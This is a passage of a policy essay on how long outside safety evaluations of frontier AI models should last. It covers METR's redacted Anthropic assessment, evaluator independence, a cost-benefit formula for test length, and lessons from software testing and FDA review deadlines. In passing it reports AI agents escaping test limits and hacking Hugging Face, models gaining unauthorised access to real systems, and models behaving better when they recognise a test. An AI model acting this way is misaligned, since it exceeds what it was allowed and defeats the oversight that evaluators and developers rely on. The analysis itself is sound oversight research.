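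While the release is delayed, the developer may go on using the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. According to ABC News, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. A developer that postpones only the release keeps this benefit, so the delay reduces its sales more than its technical lead. The developer also gets further ahead of the public, and a later release does not reduce the risks of using the model inside the company.

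Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it applies a new frontier model to research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, and *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the proposed range as 60 to 90 days. Suppose both this wait and a 28-day outside evaluation start when training ends, and the model goes on sale as soon as the evaluation is over. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers could use the model for that work two weeks before the public got it. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the public would have the model at least a month before the researchers could use it for that work.

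## Whether longer independent evaluation earns trust

A delay of a few weeks might be worth its cost to a developer if people trusted the developer more afterwards. For that trust to be deserved, a longer evaluation would have to make people more confident and also justify that confidence. The argument that it does both has four premises:

1. The evaluator had enough time to find serious problems.
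2. The evaluator is independent, so it would report those problems even if the developer objected.
3. The evaluator can publish what it found.
4. The people whose trust is at stake hear about the evaluation and can judge how good it was.

If all four premises hold and the evaluator finds nothing serious, people have good reason to trust the developer more. Longer access directly supports only the premise about time, and it may make independence and publication harder. An evaluator who spends months inside a company gets to know its staff and sees more of what the company wants to keep secret.

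### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best test of the argument so far is METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 57 weekdays, that comes to about 140 person-days. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. The investigation shows what can happen when evaluators get far more time than usual, although it was not a test of a single model before release.

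METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

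Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

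Readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept its estimate of about a twofold acceleration, because the public figures are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evidence of this kind is what outside experts would most need to see, because they might interpret it differently.

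In eleven weeks, METR learned things that nobody without inside access could have, but one could object that even this was not enough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from an August report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

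METR found this by comparing two versions of a document, which it could have done in much less time. The example therefore supports deeper access more than longer access.

### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view on the hard scientific questions. They could also tell more easily which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly with a company.

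Cotra's example is METR's report on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She thinks any careful reader can interpret this report about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret it, although Cotra had accepted that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible.

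METR did secure the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. These disclosures let readers see that the November conclusions depend more on METR's word than those in the *Frontier Risk Report* do.

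Sometimes readers have to trust the developer as well. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A reader who shares that confidence is relying on OpenAI's honesty as well as METR's judgement.

The redactions in the November report have caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that withholding the redacted text "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

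In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

This is one politician's reaction, and Byrne may have been wary of AI companies already. But it suggests that more access for evaluators doesn't automatically produce more trust. Anthropic had an unredacted report to withhold only because METR had seen the data.

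A confidential copy might be a reasonable compromise. The committee could check METR's reasoning, probably with expert help, and Anthropic's competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked the copy. The public would have to trust the committee, but METR's judgement would no longer be the only outside one.

### Reviews that lowered confidence

Good scrutiny can also give people reasons to trust a developer less. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

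They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would probably have been more confident than that. Yet METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could reach these conclusions without spending months inside the company, but it needed access to that non-public version and permission to criticise it.

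METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of an earlier risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it instead.

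These reviews help a regulator judge how much confidence is justified. They also mean that a more thorough evaluation may reduce trust, at least at first, so a developer that cares mainly about its reputation has less reason to volunteer for one.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access close to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues flatly that METR is not, and gives four reasons.

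The most serious conflict of interest, according to Gyges, comes from personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. The third reason is METR's financial ties to AI companies and their investors. AI companies give METR free tokens that would be worth millions of dollars if sold. METR also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

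The last reason is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges considers this the least important of the four, but it may be the hardest to answer, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no friends in the industry. Lawrence Chan described the same problem to Axios when he said that evaluators have to stay on companies' good side.

Some of these objections are weaker than others. Two or three people can investigate a single question, though METR's small size would be a serious problem if it had to oversee everything Anthropic does. The free tokens probably give METR little incentive to favor Anthropic, since it mostly used them for data analysis in the November assessment, although losing them would make its work harder.

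METR's record is the best evidence against the concern that it only wants to please Anthropic. METR published criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by July.

But in each of these reviews METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. That may be because it was low, or because evaluators felt free to criticise a company's reasoning but less free to reject its conclusion. The finding that research had sped up was also not clearly against Anthropic's interests, because Amodei had been warning about the same thing since September and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with it. A harder test would come if METR thought a model too dangerous to use and Anthropic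 disagreed.

The publication terms matter for the same reason. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not alter their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because evaluators may soften a draft before they send it. Under the November terms, Anthropic could still remove evidence, but METR could tell readers that it had done so.

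A rough calculation using the detection curve assumed earlier suggests that the public could gain more from guaranteed publication of an evaluator's findings than from doubling the evaluator's time. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, an evaluator tests it for ten business days, and there is an even chance that any danger it finds never becomes public. If the public hears no warning, the remaining risk is 3.7%. Ten more days of testing would lower it to 3.1%, while guaranteed publication without the extra days would lower it to 2.3%.

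Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review it for conflicts of interest. Readers would then no longer have to rely on METR's own account of its ties, though the review would not protect METR's access.

Some benefits of outside scrutiny don't depend on independence, because an evaluator's request can lead a developer's own staff to find problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

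### Regulators and legislators

Officials have the best chance of judging an evaluation, because they can question the people involved and sometimes demand documents. At a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the full November report.

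In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the British government how confident it was that developers were testing their models well enough before release. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

Officials can also offer more reassurance than the facts support. When an MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause a release, a minister replied on 3 December that UK AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The minister didn't mention this or say how long the institute's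 tests last. Both statements can be true, since the institute tests other models, but someone who read only the minister's answer would probably think its testing was more complete than it is.

### Business customers and investors

Business customers can learn whether a model is useful and fairly reliable by trying it on their own work. They learn little about rare catastrophes this way, and much of the harm from those would fall on other people. A customer may therefore value an outside evaluation without caring much whether it took one week or four.

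Investors have another reason to discount safety findings. A report that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast may attract shareholders even if it frightens legislators. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions both that finding and Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO", its first sale of shares to the public. METR's criticism evidently didn't prevent a successful sale, but the share price reflects too many other things to show whether METR made investors trust Anthropic's safety claims more or less.

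### What the public wants

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of US adults surveyed supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to disclose the results of their safety tests. The survey of 1,690 adults took place in June and had a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

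Voters in both parties support AI safety testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% said companies should test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing before release. The Institute for Family Studies found that Trump and Harris voters were equally and overwhelmingly in favour of safety testing for both national security and family well-being.

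There is less evidence on whether people would accept slower releases. A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, found majority support for independent expert testing. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* reports that the survey ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, and that 80% of US adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This suggests that many people would accept some delay for safety. But the question was about rules in general, so the result doesn't show whether they would wait four weeks for a longer evaluation.

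People who want outside testing may also not believe its results. They may demand it because they distrust companies, and go on distrusting them after a model passes. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports that only 31% of 3,007 US adults surveyed in May 2025 trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Anyone crediting outside evaluation for the rise would have to show that people knew about it.

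The public may care who does the testing. In a survey with 2,036 interviews in August and September 2025, Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. The experts' six-point lead over the companies is small given the near-unanimous support for independent review, though governing AI is a broader job than testing it.

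Most people would also find it hard to judge a detailed evaluation. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 US adults, most claimed a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI, but few claimed advanced knowledge. Most people are likely to hear about evaluations through the press. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, described METR's November assessment as "heavily redacted" and said it had sparked fears of AI improving itself without human help. The summary doesn't mention that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, so its readers had little reason to feel reassured by that.

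None of these surveys varies the length of an evaluation, so they can't show whether longer access earns more trust. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by describing the same model and the same clean result to two random groups, telling one that the evaluator had five business days and the other that it had 20, and then asking both how much they trusted the developer. With a sample the size of Verasight's and a similar margin of error, a difference of more than about six percentage points would be statistically significant.

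The researchers should also vary the quality of the evaluation. If people trusted a developer equally after 20 days of superficial testing and 20 days of thorough testing, any trust gained from a longer evaluation would come from its length, regardless of what the evaluator did.

### Trust that a brief evaluation has not earned

A brief evaluation can raise trust too much if a developer cites it in a system card without explaining its limits. Suppose the developer truthfully writes that an outside organisation tested the model and found no serious problems, but doesn't mention that the testing took only five business days. With the same detection curve and a 5% prior risk, a reader who assumes it took 20 days would put the remaining risk at 1.1%, about a third of the 3.4% that five days of testing supports.

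Readers may also take an evaluator's name as an endorsement. METR has had to explain that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots, not audits.

Even a candid system card doesn't fully solve the problem, because most people will never see it. Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had only three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, and that Apollo gave no formal assessment. A careful reader of the card could take both facts into account, but a journalist or minister with room for one sentence may write only that outside experts tested the model.

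A long evaluation can mislead in the same way if the developer advertises its length but doesn't mention that the evaluators had a low usage cap or limited access to the model.

Developers could prevent much of this with a short statement next to each outside result. It would give the number of working days and testers, the version tested, any usage caps, the tests the evaluator wanted to run but couldn't, and whether the developer could veto or redact the findings. The evaluator should write the statement, because the developer has an interest in making the evaluation sound thorough.

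## Choosing a length: when one more day is worth its cost

An outside evaluation is worth extending for as long as one more day of it prevents more harm, on average, than that day costs. To turn this rule into a number of days, one needs four inputs:

- p, the probability that the model is dangerous, before anyone tests it
- k, the detection rate, which is roughly the chance that a day of testing finds a danger nobody has found yet
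- H, the harm that finding the danger before release would prevent
- c, the cost of one more business day

With the detection curve assumed earlier, T business days of testing find a danger with probability 1 − e^(−kT), so on average they prevent harm worth pH(1 − e^(−kT)). The derivative of this, pkHe^(−kT), is the harm that one more day prevents. It shrinks as T grows, and the evaluation should stop once it has fallen to c. Solving for T gives the best length:

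T* = (1/k) ln(pkH/c)

Suppose p is 5%, k is 0.08 and c is $13 million, the earlier estimate of what a business day of delay costs when a new model adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer $5 billion (H) in lawsuits, new restrictions and lost customers. Then pkH is $20 million, and T* is 12.5 × ln(20/13), or about 5 business days. The fifth day prevents an expected $14.0 million of harm, but the sixth prevents only $12.9 million, slightly less than the $13 million it costs.

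Suppose the same release would cost society as a whole $50 billion. Then pkH is $200 million, and T* is 12.5 × ln(200/13), or about 34 business days. All these inputs are assumptions, so neither result is a recommendation for a real model.

### Why a developer stops too early

The developer in this example ends the evaluation 29 business days earlier than would be best for society, because it pays the full cost of the delay but bears only a tenth of the harm. If a developer bears a share s of the harm, its evaluation is too short by (1/k) ln(1/s) business days. With k = 0.08, that is about 9 business days if it bears half of the harm and 58 if it bears a hundredth.

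This formula doesn't include the probability of danger or the cost of delay, and it holds as long as the developer has some reason to test. So a developer and a regulator could agree completely on how risky the model is and what a day of delay costs, and still want evaluations of very different lengths.

Five days of testing would leave society $759 million better off on average, after subtracting the cost of the delay. The gain would be $1.89 billion with 34 days of testing. It would be $1.74 billion with 20 days, or 92% of the 34-day gain, so society can get most of the benefit without knowing the best length exactly.

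If courts made the developer pay the whole $50 billion, it would choose 34 days without a legal requirement. But a start-up worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so a legal minimum period would affect its choice more than liability would.

### How much the inputs matter

The table changes one input at a time. The two alternative costs are the earlier estimates for models that add 1% and 20% to revenue.

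| Change | Developer's best length (business days) | Society's best length (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 34 |
| p = 1% | 0 | 14 |
| p = 20% | 23 | 51 |
| k = 0.04 | 0 | 51 |
| k = 0.16 | 7 | 21 |
| c = $2.6 million | 26 | 54 |
| c = $52 million | 0 | 17 |

Doubling or halving p, H or c changes the best length by 8.7 business days, unless it reaches zero first. If the detection rate falls, so that each day of testing finds less, the best length for society increases, but the best length for the developer drops to zero because even the first day is no longer worth its cost to the developer.

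T* is zero when pkH is no larger than c. With the original inputs, a developer that expects to lose less than $3.25 billion, or thinks the chance of danger is below 3.25%, won't delay its release by even a day. Society would want some delay unless the chance was below 0.325%.

Even with a result of zero, the developer may still have reason to allow outside testing, because a day of testing costs $13 million only if it delays the release. If the developer needs another 15 business days to finish its safeguards, supporting an evaluator during that time costs about $10,000 a day under the earlier assumptions, and each day prevents more than $6 million of expected harm to the developer. The 16th day would delay the release, so it would cost $13 million and prevent only $5.8 million of expected harm. The developer should therefore test for 15 days, three times as long as the formula suggests,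 although 34 would still be best for society.

The formula also goes wrong if the first days produce no results. Five days of testing leave the developer only $17 million better off. If the evaluator first needs three days to set up, and those days also delay the release, they cost another $39 million and the developer would be better off with no evaluation. Society would still gain far more than it lost. A developer may therefore agree to an evaluation only if the set-up is done before the window opens.

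### When the calculation breaks down

Finding a danger prevents harm only if the developer acts on the finding. If there is an even chance that it will release the model anyway, the expected benefit halves, and the best length for society drops from 34 to 26 business days. If the release date can't move and there is no time for repairs, the best length is zero, because the evaluation can't prevent anything. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a release, but those results came from its own researchers.

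The calculation also assumes that a harmless model always passes. Wrongly holding one back for four weeks would cost $259 million. If that happened to one harmless model in 20, the average cost would be about $12 million per evaluation, which is most of what the developer gains from five days of testing.

H includes only harm that the developer can't prevent without catching the problem before launch. It excludes harm from the developer's own earlier use of the model, and harm the developer can still prevent after release by withdrawing or repairing a model that runs on its own computers. H is probably larger for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

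The least certain input is k, and the real curve may level off well below 100%. If the evaluator can't find half of all dangers however long the evaluation lasts, the prior probability of a danger it can find is 2.5%, and the best length for society again drops to 26 days. The evaluation is shorter because further testing would achieve less, not because the model is safer.

The formula gives the best length for an evaluation, but it doesn't determine whether the model should be released afterwards. This limit matters most for extreme harms. If a dangerous release would cost society $10 trillion, the formula gives about 100 business days. But if half of the dangers are undetectable, an expected loss of $250 billion remains however long the testing lasts. A model that adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue brings in about $3.4 billion a year, so on these assumptions nobody should release it.

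A day may also cost society more or less than it costs the developer. If the developer's customers turn to a rival with an equally good model, society loses much less than $13 million a day. If they have no good alternative, their losses add to the developer's. Halving society's daily cost would lengthen the best evaluation to 43 business days, and doubling that cost would shorten the evaluation to 26.

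### How software engineers decide when to stop testing

Software engineers have used a formula of the same form since around 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate the version by Goel and Okumoto. In it, testing would eventually find a faults, and each has a detection rate of b. Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂, a larger amount, after release. Each day of testing costs c₃, which can include the cost of delivering late. The cheapest release time is

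T* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

This is the same rule as the one for AI models, except that the number of faults replaces the probability of danger and the extra cost of a late repair replaces the harm.

In an invented example, a program has 100 faults and b is 0.05 a day. A repair costs $1,000 during testing and $11,000 after release, and a day of testing costs $5,000. The total cost is lowest with a release after 46 days of testing. About ten faults remain at that point, and finding them before release would cost more than repairing them afterward.

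Under the formula, the company should release the program untested if testing or delay costs too much. If late repairs are very expensive relative to the program's usefulness, the solution tends towards never using it.

A company doesn't have to fix the length of testing in advance. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes 1988 work by Dalal and Mallows, who treated testing as a series of decisions about whether to stop or continue, and looked for the stopping rule with the lowest expected loss. In *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software* (1990), they note that the losses may include missed opportunities if the company keeps testing and unhappy customers if it releases the software.

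An evaluator could also decide when to stop as it goes. It would stop once the remaining risk falls below c/(kH), which is 3.25% for the developer in the example and 0.325% for society. Suppose that on the tenth day the evaluator sees the model trying to hide its actions and raises its risk estimate to 20%. From society's point of view, the evaluation should then continue for about another 51 business days. An access agreement with a fixed end date doesn't allow for this, so an option to extend could be worth more than a few guaranteed extra days.

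Software testing differs from AI evaluation most in how much data it produces. A software team that finds 60 faults in a month can see whether the rate is falling and estimate how many are left. An AI evaluator may look for a single dangerous property and find nothing, which gives little information about k. An AI model may also behave better because it has recognised a test, which ordinary software doesn't do.

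An evaluator may receive a new model checkpoint in the second week, much as software testers often work on code that is still changing. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, call the assumption that code stays frozen during testing "usually unwarranted" and offer a framework that doesn't rely on it.

### What happened when drug reviews had deadlines

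US drug approval provides better evidence on what happens when reviewers run short of time, because researchers have followed hundreds of drugs for years after approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has worked to deadlines in return. The deadline was six months for the most important new drugs and 12 months for the others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to ten months.

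KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadline. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) says that missing too many deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug later left the market or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

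The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. When Carpenter extended the data through 2007, the figures rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

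The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Calculated from the rounded percentages, the odds of a severe problem were about 5.3 times as high for near-deadline drugs in the original data, 3.4 times as high after the correction and 2.3 times as high with the extra years.

In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues first found that deadlines changed the FDA's timing. For the most important drugs, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

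Carpenter and colleagues then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They suspected that the final discussions, in which reviewers settle a drug's label and how to manage its risks, suffered most.

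On the FDA's side, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and controls they consider plausible, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Both sides had been in this dispute before, and Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study.

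A different team, Downing and colleagues, later found a link too. They followed 222 drugs, all approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% had a later safety event, and that approval near a deadline was significantly associated with higher rates of these events. But the team's definition of a safety event included FDA safety communications, which can be much less serious than a withdrawal.

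The main weakness of all these studies is that nobody assigned drugs to be approved near a deadline. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with the most worrying data, and such drugs could cause more harm even after an unhurried review.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly get around this by studying December, which isn't a formal deadline anywhere they looked. Regulators in several countries still approved unusually many drugs that month, apparently to finish pending work before the new year. In the US and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs.

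US drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others, so it is hard to attribute the result to companies timing their riskier applications for a busy month. Cohen and colleagues also found that December's drugs were no more novel, though they could have been harder to judge in some other way. Overall, the evidence makes it fairly likely that rushed reviews let some safety problems through, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

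### What the drug evidence means for AI evaluations

None of these studies measured what happens when a review lasts longer. Drugs approved near the deadline had more problems, even though a drug approved in the sixth month had a longer review than one approved in the fourth. The studies are about pressure at the end of a review, so they support leaving some slack before an AI model's launch date more directly than they support a longer access window. An evaluator who has 20 business days but must finish the report on the last afternoon could still make the mistakes of a rushed reviewer.

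Cohen and colleagues suggest a holding tank, in which drugs approved during a year-end rush get one more check before they go on sale. A developer could do something similar by leaving a few days between the evaluator's report and the release, which would also give it time to act on the findings.

The drug evidence also shows that delaying access can do more harm than speeding it up. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law and its successor saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the life-years lost to drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000. They valued the benefit of faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

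If those estimates are right, the old reviews were too slow, even though faster ones let some dangerous drugs through. But drug reviews take much longer than AI evaluations. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Extending an AI evaluation from five business days to 20 adds only three weeks. A dangerous AI model could also harm people who never used it, whereas an unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it.

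Some problems may also go undetected however long a review or evaluation lasts. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most easily quantified information from a drug's review was not associated with later safety events. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these events with the data they have. Drug reviewers at least start with years of clinical trials and can refuse approval, whereas an outside AI evaluator often has to produce most of the evidence during the access window and can't stop the release.

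Nobody could repeat the drug studies for AI models yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference as large as 5% versus 15%, researchers would need about 140 models with short evaluations and 140 with long ones, but METR has published only fifteen evaluation reports since 2023. Developers also replace their models within months, which leaves little time for rare problems to show up.

Evaluators could measure the detection rate more directly by testing models with planted dangerous behaviours and recording the day they find each one. If they found ten of 30 planted behaviours within five business days, k would be about 0.08. Continuing for 20 or 40 days would show whether the curve keeps rising or levels off. Planted behaviours might be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the measured rate would probably be an upper limit.

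## The 20-business-day standard and government testing rules

Developers have reasons to stop testing too early, so a regulator might set a minimum length. The closest thing to such a rule is the 20-business-day standard in the European Union's Code of Practice, though the Code's wording is less strict than a fixed minimum.

### What the Code asks for

Under Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers should give the people who evaluate their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. For example, the appendix states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most kinds of systemic risk and most evaluation methods. The systemic risks that every developer has to consider are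 weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Developers who sign the Code therefore promise adequate time, and the Code treats 20 business days as usually adequate. A developer might keep that promise by allowing 12 days for a familiar automated test, or break it by allowing only 20 days for a completely new method.

Some summaries present the example as a requirement. Charnock and colleagues write in one passage that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and in another that the Code "requires" this. If it were required, an evaluation of 19 business days would usually be a breach, whatever it involved.

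The example's 20 days include design and analysis, which evaluators can partly do without the model. The Code doesn't explicitly require developers to provide any version of the model for the whole period, let alone the final one. A developer might send some documents on the first day and a working model on the eleventh, and still count 20 days. The evaluator could object under the rest of the appendix, in which developers also promise adequate access, information, computing and engineering support. That support includes fixing bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

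The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, and the 20-day figure doesn't bind them.

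### When a developer can skip outside evaluation

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories will have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes both exceptions in its summary of the Code.

A developer needs no outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way it could cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have reached the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment.

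This exception rarely fits a new flagship model, which usually scores higher than its predecessor. But developers may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and they make that judgement themselves. OpenAI might have argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max qualified, since METR considered it a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. Newer reference models must have had a full assessment, which seems to stop a developer from using the exception for one model after another, each slightly more capable than the last.

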